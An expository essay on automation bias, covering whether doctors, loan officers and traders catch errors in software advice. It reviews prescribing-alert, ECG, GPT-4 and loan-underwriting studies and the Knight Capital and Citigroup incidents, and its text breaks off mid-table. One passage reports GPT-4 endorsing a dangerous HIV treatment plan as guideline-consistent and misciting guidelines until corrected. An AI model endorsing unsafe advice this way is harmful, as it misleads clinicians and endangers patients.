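A doctor who doubts a warning about a medicine can look the medicine up, while a radiologist who doubts a suggestion can do little except look at the image again. Prescribing is a structured task, and doctors can often use a drug reference to determine whether a medicine is safe for a particular patient. Diagnosis is more open, because the doctor has to decide what to ask, which symptoms matter and what could explain them, and cannot look up the answer for a particular patient. On the rational-effort account, doctors should catch more wrong advice about prescriptions than about diagnoses, because advice about prescriptions takes less effort to check.

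### Medicines that students could look up

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree each enter prescriptions for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list of three or eight medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient, and students were supposed to leave it out. A pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers as potentially lethal and five as serious. Students could open a standard drug reference from the prescribing screen.

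For a third of the patients, the software correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. For another third, it missed the dangerous medicine and falsely warned about a safe one. For the rest, the alerts were switched off, and the students knew this. They had also learned beforehand that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them against the reference.

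| Alerts | Missed the dangerous medicine | Left out the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Right | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the dangerous prescriptions, but students did worse with wrong alerts than with none. If both kinds of error count equally and students behave the same way however often the software fails, they would do better without it only if its alerts were wrong for more than about a third of patients. Hospital software seems to be wrong less often than that. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites earlier reviews in which computerised ordering and decision support reduced prescribing errors.

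For a rough comparison, software acting alone could block every medicine it flagged and allow the rest. It would then make no errors when its alerts were right and two per patient when they were wrong. The students caught 22 per cent of the dangers the software failed to flag and rejected 36 per cent of its false alerts, an average catch rate of 29 per cent. When the alerts were right, the students made the wrong choice about 7 per cent of the time. By the error formula, their review would reduce errors only if the software failed for more than about 19 per cent of patients. Few hospitals would accept software that failed so often, but a qualified doctor would probably catch more of its errors than these students did.

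Lyell and colleagues report that wrong alerts increased prescribing errors by 86.6 per cent. This figure seems to compare total errors across 356 scenarios with wrong alerts and 324 without alerts, in which case the increase per scenario is about 70 per cent. In most of the extra errors, students left out a safe medicine after a false alert. Students also made 314 errors unrelated to the alerts, mostly slips in copying the prescriptions.

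### What the students checked

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) analysed the prescribing software's records of which medicines the students looked up. The analysis left out the scenarios in which the original experiment had interrupted students with another task.

| Alerts | Looked up the dangerous medicine | Missed it after looking it up | Missed it without looking it up |
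|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Right | 44.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Wrong | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

When the software gave a false alert, students looked up the flagged medicine about half the time, but the medicine that was actually dangerous only 15 per cent of the time. The alert may have led them to check the wrong medicine. As in the flight simulations, nothing prompted people to look for what the machine had missed.

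Less checking explains only part of the harm. Students missed 47 per cent of the dangers without alerts and 77 per cent with wrong alerts. If students with wrong alerts had looked up the dangerous medicine as often as those without alerts, and their miss rates had otherwise stayed the same, they would have missed about 65 per cent. Most of the remaining difference comes from students who did not open the reference. Without alerts, these students avoided 42.5 per cent of the dangerous medicines, presumably from what they already knew, but with wrong alerts they avoided only 17.2 per cent. The lack of a warning seems to have discouraged students from using their own knowledge as well as the reference. This split is rough, because the students who skipped the reference in one condition may have known more than those who skipped it in the other.

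Nearly half of the students who looked a medicine up after a wrong alert still missed the danger, a result that Lyell and colleagues compare to the "looking-but-not-seeing" of the space-capsule experiments. However, 35 per cent also missed it after reading the same reference with the alerts switched off. Much of this failure therefore had little to do with trusting the alerts. The students may not have known how to apply what they read to the patient.

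Time pressure cannot explain the results, because the students had no time limit and, in these scenarios, no other task. With longer lists of medicines, they spent a smaller share of their time on the reference but were no more prone to automation bias. In a separate analysis of the same experiment, students who missed dangerous medicines had experienced less mental load than those who caught them. This fits the idea of a cognitive miser who feels no need to think harder, but it does not show that more effort would have been enough to catch the errors.

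### Electrocardiograms that arrive with a reading

An electrocardiogram (ECG) traces the heart's electrical activity. Many machines supply an interpretation with the trace, so doctors often see it before forming their own. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* compared automatic readings with a careful analysis of ECGs from 526 patients and found that about 39 per cent were wrong.

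Doctors' readings tend to follow the computer's, whether it is right or wrong. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), readers were more accurate when given a single correct proposal and substantially less accurate when given a single incorrect one. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), which tested 105 doctors in specialist training, describes computer misreadings as common and harmful to physicians' interpretations.

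Even so, doctors seem to reject many wrong readings. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of ECGs that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs for it in 10 per cent. If doctors caught three-quarters of all wrong readings and the computer was wrong 39 per cent of the time, their review would reduce errors unless they also wrongly changed more than about 48 per cent of the right readings. But the catch rate and the computer's error rate come from different studies, and doctors may find atrial fibrillation easier to rule out than other conditions.

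*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* covered 159,630 readings in ordinary practice, of which doctors changed about 30 per cent. Doctors with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7 per cent, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5 per cent, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4 per cent. The study describes this as an increasing trend, but the most experienced group changed only slightly more readings than the least experienced. The rates do not show which doctors were more accurate, because they include both corrections of wrong readings and changes to right ones.

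Doctors changed more of the software's readings when the heart rate was abnormal or the trace showed slow conduction through the heart's main chambers. Evans and Stanovich would expect such difficult cases to prompt deliberation. Doctors also changed more readings from older versions of the software. If those versions made more mistakes, this suggests that doctors noticed at least some of the extra ones.

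### Trials of advice from GPT-4

Drug alerts and ECG readings each address a narrow question, whereas a language model can suggest diagnoses from a free-text description of the patient. The first randomised trials used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In one, described by both Sánchez and Goh's team at Stanford, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those with only conventional resources scored 74 per cent. This difference could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent.

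The doctors who could consult the model apparently lost points by underusing good advice, as Agarwal's radiologists had. Submitting the model's answers unreviewed would have produced a higher average score on these cases. But whoever writes a case has already questioned the patient and chosen which facts to include, so the result doesn't show that the model could have replaced a doctor at the bedside.

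Results were better in a second trial, which tested decisions about treatment and other management. GPT-4 significantly improved physicians' scores, but physicians using it still did no better than the model alone.

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would change a decision they had already made. Fifty American physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest symptoms and answered four multiple-choice questions about risk and treatment. They could use any source except a language model. After each question, they received advice from GPT-4 and could revise their answer. The researchers had generated the advice for the first two questions in advance, and the doctors questioned the chatbot themselves for the other two.

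Half of the doctors saw a white man and half saw a Black woman reading the same script. Accuracy rose by a similar amount in both groups, from 47 to 65 per cent in the first and from 63 to 80 per cent in the second. Many of the gains came on the first question, where only 12 per cent had initially chosen to give full-dose aspirin and send the patient to an emergency department. Most had preferred a stress test within two or three days.

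The trial shows that good advice can persuade doctors, but it hardly tests whether they can resist bad advice, because the researchers planted no errors. The averages also don't show whether doctors abandoned any right answers. No group answered a second time without advice, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. However, a second look produced only small gains in the two-answer experiments on reasoning puzzles.

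The model's answers also changed over time. Goh and colleagues checked that GPT-4 gave consistent recommendations until August 2023, but by May 2024 ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department. A doctor who trusted it because of the earlier results could have received the same wrong answer that most of the physicians gave at first.

### A voice assistant that is sometimes wrong

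In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested a voice assistant that ran in every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some. This let them estimate how often doctors would have made the same mistakes as the assistant without seeing its suggestions.

Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients in April and May 2025. The researchers chose difficult cases and randomly assigned 140 consultations to be held with an AI assistant and 120 without it. The assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, with brief reasons and questions to ask. It used GPT-4o, a smaller version of that model, and more than 1,000 clinical guidelines. After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses.

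The doctors gave at least one correct diagnosis in 75 per cent of the consultations with the assistant and 65 per cent of those without it. Their first choice was correct in 56 per cent with the assistant and 51 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The table below shows how often their first choice matched the assistant's main suggestion.

| Assistant's suggestion | Matched when doctors saw it | Matched when it was hidden |
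|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion made the same mistake 57 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for doctors from whom the suggestion was hidden. The assistant's influence is therefore closer to 17 percentage points than to 57, and even that difference could be due to chance. Correct suggestions raised agreement by a similar amount.

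The doctors' first-choice diagnoses seem to have been no more accurate than the assistant's. The assistant's suggestion was right for 64 per cent of the patients in the assisted group. If every doctor who matched a right suggestion was also right, doctors gave a correct first diagnosis for only 6 of the 51 patients for whom the displayed suggestion was wrong, and a wrong one for 16 of the 89 for whom the suggestion was right. Review by doctors at those rates would reduce errors only if the assistant were wrong more than about 60 per cent of the time. This comparison may favour the assistant, because it could rate more than one diagnosis as highly likely. In an exploratory comparison, Cusacovich and colleagues found no reliable difference between assisted doctors and the assistant alone, but with so few doctors and cases they could have missed a large one.

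The assistant appeared to help most on the hardest quarter of cases, where it raised accuracy by 44 points, and to lower accuracy by 8 points on the easiest quarter. Some of this contrast is probably an artefact, because the researchers classed cases as hard or easy by how well unassisted doctors did on them in the same study. If those doctors did badly on a case by chance, the assisted group would look better by comparison even if the assistant had no effect. If they did well by chance, the assisted group would look worse.

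The doctors could not look anything up in either condition, whereas the control group in the GPT-4 diagnosis trial could. This may be partly why the assistant seemed more useful than GPT-4 had. The simulated patients and the assistant also both ran on GPT-4o, so the patients may have described their symptoms in ways that were easy for the assistant to interpret. The paper lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, among its authors' affiliations.

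These results do not fit the expectation that doctors resist wrong advice better when it is easy to check. False alerts raised the share of students who left out a safe medicine by 57 percentage points, whereas wrong suggestions raised the share of doctors who gave the matching wrong diagnosis by about 17. The experiments differed in too many ways to attribute this gap to the tasks alone. Medical students have less experience to weigh against a computer's advice, and leaving out a medicine can feel like the cautious choice. A false alert also raises a concern that few people would have had unaided, while the assistant's mistakes were often ones that doctors already made without it, so its advice could add fewer errors.

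### Explanations, training and outside tests

Doctors matched more than half of the voice assistant's wrong suggestions even though it gave brief reasons, which could in principle have helped them spot the bad advice. Cusacovich and colleagues conclude from earlier research that explanations can affect trust but do not reliably prevent over-reliance. Pesapane's heatmaps seemed to halve the influence of wrong recommendations on radiologists. The heatmaps pointed to something in the image that radiologists could inspect, whereas written reasons may repeat the machine's mistake in a more convincing form.

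In 2023, Schwartz and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a plan to treat a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection of the membranes around the brain. The plan looked orderly and thorough but contained two dangerous recommendations. One was to start HIV drugs soon, although a randomised trial had found that this increased deaths. The other was to treat raised pressure in the skull mainly with drugs instead of draining fluid.

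They then asked GPT-4 to assess the plan, and it called the plan comprehensive and consistent with guidelines. When asked for a reference, it cited guidelines that recommend against starting HIV drugs so early. It changed its answer only after the user mentioned the trial. The user could correct both models only because they already knew the evidence. Later models may handle this case correctly, but a doctor outside the specialty would face the same difficulty with any error she did not recognise.

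Teaching doctors about AI does not remove the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial in which a language model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. A doctor can know that models make mistakes without knowing which answer is wrong. Similarly, the medical students knew that alerts could be wrong but still followed most of the false ones.

A doctor can notice that one patient's risk score makes no sense, but she needs results from many patients to discover that a model's scores are poor in general. Sánchez also discusses a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. It had an area under the curve of 0.63, meaning that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

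Such testing is even more important when no doctor reviews the output. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, a system diagnosed eye damage from the disease without a specialist checking its results at the time. It found 87.2 per cent of cases and cleared 90.7 per cent of people without the condition, which met the targets set in advance for US regulators. The trial measured the system's accuracy alone, but did not test whether specialist review would have improved or worsened its results.

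### Colonoscopy after the software is switched off

Colonoscopy offers some evidence on whether doctors lose skill when software does part of their work. The doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious areas during the procedure. Sánchez reports two randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in a larger share of patients when they used the software. The share rose from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent in a trial of 685 patients, and from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent in a trial of 1,058. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

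A 2025 study compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software before and after they began using it routinely. Their detection rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. This may be because they had less practice at searching for themselves, which would fit De Neys's hybrid model.

The before-and-after design cannot establish that explanation, because the patients, staffing or workload may have changed between the two periods. Doctors may also have used the software more for some kinds of patient than others, which would have changed the mix of patients examined without it. Detection rates are sensitive to such differences, as the unaided rates of 20 and 40 per cent in the two trials suggest. Sánchez therefore treats the fall as a reason for further study, not as proof that doctors lost skill.

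Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They may have grown used to prompts and searched less actively when none appeared, a habit they could perhaps correct within days. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for several months, then have all of them work without it for long enough to see whether any difference faded.

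If the loss is real, its effect would depend on how often doctors worked without the software. Taking all the figures at face value, a gain of 9 to 14 points with the software would outweigh a loss of 6 points without it if doctors used the software in more than about 30 to 40 per cent of examinations. This assumes that doctors who became worse at searching alone would still do as well with the software, but they would also be less likely to find the adenomas it failed to mark.

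## Loan decisions with and without a loan officer

A lender learns whether a decision was right only months or years later, and only if it made the loan. Researchers can still randomly assign real applications to different decision processes and compare the financial results. The results of two such experiments seem to conflict. In one, a car-loan company earned more when software replaced its underwriters, the employees who decide whether to lend and on what terms. In the other, suppliers had fewer late payments when they gained more freedom to depart from the credit limits that software recommended.

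### Car loans priced by software

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied an American company that buys subprime car loans, which go to people with poor credit records. When a customer chooses a car, the dealer sends the credit application to several lenders. Interested lenders submit bids for the loan, and the dealer picks the best one.

From 2013, the company randomly sent half of its applications to software and half to human underwriters. About 2 million applications went through this process and led to 140,000 loans, according to slides that Jansen and colleagues presented in 2021.

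An underwriter read the application, accepted or rejected it, and set the interest rate and the discount at which the company would buy the loan. Company guidelines helped her sort borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own rates. The software took over all of these steps and entered the borrower's details into an equation instead of using tiers, so it could also respond to differences between borrowers in the same tier. The experiment therefore compares an underwriter with software working alone, and does not test what a human reviewer would have added to the software.

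Jansen and colleagues measured profit as a share of what the company paid for the loan:

profit ratio = (payments + money recovered after default − purchase price) / purchase price

Payments and recoveries count at their present value, so later money counts for less. If the company pays $15,000 for a loan and collects money with a present value of $19,000, the ratio is about 27 per cent. The measure leaves out underwriters' pay, so any saving on staff would be an additional gain.

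The software's loans had a profit ratio 2.7 percentage points higher than the underwriters' average of 26.4 per cent. Many loans were still running, so the researchers forecast their remaining payments with a model trained on older loans. Only about 13 per cent of the loans had reached the end of their original term, but the gap among those was 2.5 points, so the result does not depend on the forecasts.

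The default rate on the software's loans was 1.6 percentage points lower than on the underwriters' loans, a relative reduction of nearly 7 per cent. Its loans also carried interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher, so some of the extra profit came from higher interest. The lower default rate is therefore stronger evidence of better judgement about who will repay than the extra profit is.

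The software's advantage was largest among borrowers with low credit scores and high debts relative to their income. The online appendix by Jansen and colleagues gives the difference in profit ratio, in percentage points:

| Credit score | High debt-to-income ratio | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.31 | 3.98 | 2.39 |
| Medium | 3.52 | 2.92 | 1.77 |
| High | 2.44 | 2.45 | 2.64 |

By these two measures of risk, the software outperformed people by 2.64 points even among the safest borrowers, about the same as its average advantage over all loans. The published abstract, however, describes people and software as performing similarly on low-risk, less complex loans.

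### A rule that underwriters could exploit

The company restricted loans to high-risk borrowers when the loan exceeded 125 per cent of the car's value, or $12,500 on a $10,000 car. An underwriter could avoid the restrictions by keeping a risky loan just under the limit. Underwriters also had a reason to offer low rates. According to *Human vs. Machine* (2020), an early draft of the paper, they tried to maximise a monthly commission while keeping a high chance of winning the auction.

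Human underwriters' loans clustered just below the limit, and those loans performed badly. For loans just below the limit, the software's profit ratio was 7.5 points higher than the underwriters', compared with 2.3 points higher for other loans near the limit. The software's three-year default rate was about 9 points lower for loans just below the limit and 1 point lower for the others.

These loans suggest that the software did better partly because it earned no commission. The company might have gained some of the same benefit by changing how it paid its underwriters instead of replacing them. Pay cannot easily explain the whole gap, though, since the software also did better on loans away from the limit.

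Inconsistency explained much of the advantage of statistical formulas over clinicians, but it seems to explain only a small part of the software's advantage over underwriters. Jansen and colleagues predicted each interest rate from the characteristics of the borrower, car and loan. Underwriters' rates differed from these predictions only slightly more than the software's did.

### A slider for changing the credit limit

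Many suppliers act as lenders by letting business customers pay after delivery. For *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with Credit2B, a company that rates these customers. Costello sat on its advisory board. Credit2B used a neural network, a program that learns patterns from past cases, to estimate whether a customer would pay on time. It then gave the supplier a score and a recommended credit limit.

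The experiment covered 428 suppliers with nearly 500,000 customers. On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers gained a slider, initially set to the recommended limit, that let them lower or raise the limit within a range calculated by Credit2B. They were instructed to adjust the limit if they had private information about the customer. The adjusted limit appeared in the credit report, which staff at many suppliers needed to get a loan approved.

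Costello and colleagues describe the suppliers without the slider as a benchmark for the model alone, but those suppliers could also depart from its recommendations. Before the experiment, the credit customers were using differed from the recommended limit by an average of 51 per cent in both groups. A person made the decision in both groups, so the experiment compares more discretion with less.

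Nobody knows how often suppliers used the slider, because the platform did not save their adjustments. Costello and colleagues inferred its use from the amounts lent. The average difference between the amount lent and the recommended limit grew by about 18 percentage points more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it.

The suppliers seem to have moved credit between customers, since their total lending did not change detectably. When they lent above the recommended limit, they exceeded it by much more than before, but when they lent below it, the shortfall grew only a little. Costello and colleagues conclude that suppliers made many small cuts and fewer large increases. The difference is partly arithmetic, because a supplier can raise a customer's credit by 200 per cent but cannot cut it by more than 100 per cent. On balance, credit moved towards customers with lower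 scores.

### What happened to the suppliers' loans

Over the next two months, suppliers with the slider had a 13 per cent larger reduction in defaults, which Costello and colleagues define as credit up to 30 days overdue. This measure therefore includes customers who paid a little late. The researchers also report that fewer debts went to collection agencies, but the estimated fall of 0.6 percentage points is about as large as the entire share of customers in collection beforehand. This estimate is hard to take literally unless larger debts were much more likely to go to collection.

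Late payments fell mainly among private firms without social media accounts. The model had little public information about these firms. The slider did not reliably reduce late payments among public companies or private firms with social media accounts.

Late payments appeared to increase among customers with many competing suppliers, though the evidence for this is weaker. A supplier may accept that risk to win business. Suppliers with the slider received an estimated near doubling of orders, but the size of the increase is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 per cent more orders to nearly four times as many. Costello and colleagues report the increase as 68 per cent, but that figure is a change in the logarithm of orders, which converts to the near doubling given here.

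Two months is a short time to judge a lending decision. The car-loan experiment found no difference in defaults in the first 18 months. Trade credit falls due much sooner than a car loan, so it can provide useful evidence sooner, but a customer who pays at first may still fail to pay a few months later.

### Applicants who never get the chance to repay

A lender can count the loans that went bad, but it cannot observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. In the car-loan experiment, only about 7 per cent of applications became loans. The company refused the rest or lost them to another bidder.

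These missing outcomes make it harder to compare people with software. The company randomly assigned applications, but which ones became loans depended on who accepted the offers and at what price, so the software might have ended up with safer borrowers. Jansen and colleagues could not observe rejected applications, but they found that people and software made roughly equal numbers of loans. After they adjusted for the characteristics of the borrower, car and loan, the software's profit advantage was 2.4 points and its default rate was 2.1 points lower.

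The unadjusted figures also help measure the company's profit, because choosing borrowers is part of an underwriter's job and a refused application earns nothing. If each group receives the same number of applications and makes about the same number of loans of similar size, the group with the more profitable loans has done better for the company. However, this does not show whether the refusals were correct. Calculating the three rates in the error formula requires knowing which of the refused applicants would have repaid.

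Costello and colleagues faced less of this problem, because suppliers mostly changed the size of a credit limit instead of refusing credit. As a check, they counted customers who disappeared from a supplier's records as refused, and the results were similar. Some of those customers may just have ordered nothing that month. It also remains unknown whether customers would have repaid the credit that suppliers withheld, since a customer who repays $20,000 on time might have failed to repay $50,000.

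Missing outcomes also give a human reviewer misleading feedback. Suppose a loan officer approves 100 applicants whom software would have refused, and 30 of them default. Her employer can see all 30 mistakes. But if she refuses 100 applicants whom the software would have approved, and 80 of them would have repaid, nobody finds out about those 80 mistakes. She may learn to refuse too often, and her low default rate will make her look careful. A lender could discover such errors by approving a random sample of the applicants she refuses, but it would lose money on those who default.

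### Do the two experiments disagree?

The results are compatible, because a person who makes worse decisions than software may still improve some of its outputs. The car-loan underwriters had to judge every application themselves, whereas the suppliers started from the model's recommendation and could leave it unchanged. The suppliers' results show that more discretion can help, but not that their staff would beat the model if they worked without it.

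Suppliers also had information that was not in the model. They had recorded comments on 18 per cent of the customers for whom they departed most from the model, compared with 6 per cent of the others. Some comments contained rumours that a customer had lost its largest buyer or dismissed its whole staff. If true, these rumours resemble the broken leg that justifies overriding a formula. Car dealers sometimes gave underwriters extra information too, but a dealer who wants to complete a sale has a reason to make the customer look reliable.

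People did worst relative to the software on complex car loans, while discretion helped suppliers most with customers about whom little was known. These results are compatible because a complex application is different from one with missing information. A car buyer with a past bankruptcy, large debts and an old car may be hard to assess even when all these facts are on the form. An equation can combine those facts more reliably than a person, but it cannot use facts that nobody has entered.

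The slider's limited range and the suppliers' fixed budgets may also have prevented large mistakes. Giving one customer more credit usually meant giving others less, so suppliers had a reason to compare customers. Costello and colleagues did not test other ranges, so it is unclear whether a narrower or wider one would have worked better.

The two experiments mostly agree on incentives. In both, human discretion was associated with riskier lending where lenders were competing for business. An underwriter could earn a commission by winning a risky loan while her employer bore the loss. It could be sound business for a supplier to accept later payment in return for more orders, but this would still count as a mistake under a model that predicts only late payment.

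*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) supports the explanations based on information and incentives. The paper studies a financial technology company whose loan officers decide on small-business loans after receiving an AI recommendation. Compared with following the AI's recommendations, the officers' decisions added more profit when they used more soft information (facts that are hard to reduce to a number) and less when the officers' interests conflicted with the company's. These are patterns in the company's records, so other differences between the loans could explain part of them.

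### When the economy changes

The car-loan data come from before the Covid-19 pandemic, when past borrowers were probably a fair guide to new ones. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei examined automated car-loan decisions when the pandemic made borrowers' data less reliable. Automated underwriting worsened substantially relative to human underwriting, most of all for riskier borrowers, the group with whom software had the largest advantage in the earlier experiment.

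The software's relative decline supports Kahneman and Klein's warning about changing conditions, but the software may have started far enough ahead to remain at least as good as people. Human underwriters may have known that a borrower's employer had closed, or they may just have become more cautious with everyone.

WardsAuto reported in 2008 that several lenders had turned off their automated approval systems after heavy losses, which a bank executive called the biggest cost of automation. The article does not compare these losses with what human underwriters would have lost on the same applicants, so it does not show whether the lenders were right to blame the software.

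### Automated investment advice

In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019), D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi studied software that recommends changes to an investor's portfolio. They found that it reduced some well-known biases, such as the tendency to sell shares too soon when they have risen and keep them when they have fallen. The default-interventionist model allows for such biases even when investors take days over a decision, because they can still follow a hunch.

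The software gave these investors a calculation to compare with their own intuition, so the result supports using machine advice where people make predictable mistakes. It does not show what would happen if a bank stopped having human advisers review the software's recommendations. Investors who adopt such software may also differ from those who don't, a problem Jansen and colleagues raise about financial technology research generally.

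### Whether slow decisions are deliberate ones

The car-loan underwriters fell furthest behind the software on the most difficult applications. Under the default-interventionist model, difficult applications should instead prompt an underwriter to deliberate and correct some first impressions. Lending also seems well suited to Type 2 processing, because an underwriter reads documents and applies written rules without having to do another task at the same time.

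This result is consistent with the dual-process model, because an underwriter with limited working memory may think hard about a dozen facts and still weigh them badly. The company's guidelines made her task manageable by putting different borrowers in the same tier, which caused some of her errors. But the result is evidence against the further assumption that a person who deliberates will outperform a machine that doesn't.

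It is also unclear how slow these decisions were, because Jansen and colleagues do not report how long underwriters spent on each application. Dealers sent in applications while customers were buying cars. Some underwriters may have recognised the type of borrower and chosen a rate almost at once.

The loans just below the 125 per cent limit are hard to explain as a failure to think. An underwriter who structures a bid to stay inside the limit has probably considered both the rule and her commission. If so, more deliberation could have made her better at exploiting the rule at her employer's expense.

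The suppliers' behaviour fits the rational-effort account fairly well. They departed furthest from the model for private firms without social media accounts and for new customers, about whom the model had little data. Staff told Costello and colleagues that they investigate new customers closely, so their judgement may have added the most in those cases. A supplier with thousands of customers could not investigate them all that closely.

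A more direct test of deliberation would prompt some loan officers to think critically about a recommendation and leave others to handle it as usual. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University that comes close to this. Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. The default-interventionist model predicts this result if the officers had been approving recommendations without much thought.

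Ordering Skitka's students to check their aid did not reliably help them, perhaps because they had to keep tracking a moving target. Loan officers, by contrast, can stop and reread an application. But encouraging officers to be critical may also work without making them think more, by making them more willing to reject the software's recommendations. According to the error formula, that helps only if the software is wrong often enough.

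## Trading orders and fraud notices sent without an effective human check

A share-trading system may send thousands of orders in the time a loan officer takes to reread an application before the bank lends. A benefits agency can also program a computer to send accusations that no official has read. Knight Capital and Citigroup sent wrong orders on a large scale, and Michigan's unemployment agency sent wrong fraud accusations on a large scale. Regulators and courts later described these failures in enough detail to consider whether a human reviewer would have prevented them.

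### Old code on one server

Knight Capital, an American broker, used a program called SMARS to split large "parent" share orders into smaller "child" orders and send them to exchanges. Knight settled with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight's servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed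 to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the deployment, and nobody noticed the omission.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

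After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. SMARS turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight acquired unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

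The SEC gives only totals for the 45 minutes. On average, SMARS made nearly 1,500 trades a second, the unwanted positions grew by about $150 million a minute, and Knight lost about $10 million a minute. The pace probably varied, and the loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed the positions.

### Whether a person could have stopped the orders

Nobody could have approved the trades one by one. At five seconds each, 4 million trades would take one person more than 230 days without a break. Reviewing the 212 customer orders would not have helped either, because they were all genuine. Knight had several controls on orders before they reached SMARS, but no check at that stage, by a person or a program, could catch an error that happened later. It had too few controls on the orders leaving SMARS, and none that compared them with the orders entering it.

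Before the market opened, a second technician would have had time to compare the eight servers, and staff had 89 minutes to respond to the emails. The SEC considers that either check could have prevented the losses, but it had the benefit of hindsight. Staff had little reason to study messages that nobody had presented to them as warnings.

Senior staff also noticed at the opening that one account was building up a large volume of positions. The account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the build-up came from. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's $2 million limit, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Technology staff searched for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg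 on those servers too.

Removing the newest code is a reasonable first step when a system fails on the day of a change, so a lack of deliberation does not easily explain this mistake. The staff were trying to find the cause when they needed to disconnect the system first, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

An automatic limit can stop trading before anyone finds the cause of a problem. At the average pace, Knight's unwanted positions would have passed a $2 million limit in about a second. That limit may have been too low for a firm of Knight's size, but they would have passed even $100 million in about 40 seconds. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, but had not connected any firm-wide limit to SMARS. Like the F-16's ground-collision system, such a limit can act when people are too slow. It would sometimes stop legitimate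 trading, but a brief interruption would usually cost far less than $460 million.

### A basket more than 7,000 times too large

Citigroup's London trading business had more controls than Knight, and a trader had to confirm each order. On 2 May 2022, a trader there wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reports that the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order system created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

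The trader checked the basket's size in a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price data were unavailable that morning, so the system used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields displayed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible. Reading all the warnings would have meant scrolling through about 40 screens. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of large financial firms, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which traders could not override, and the rest were soft blocks, which they could. The trader could either cancel the whole basket or override every soft block with one click, and overrode them without scrolling down.

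One soft block concerned the basket's total value, but its message was only that the value could not be found because market data was missing. The missing data had therefore weakened two checks. A final box then showed a total of about $196 billion, the part that the hard blocks had not stopped, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the basket | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
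| Hard blocks in the order system stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
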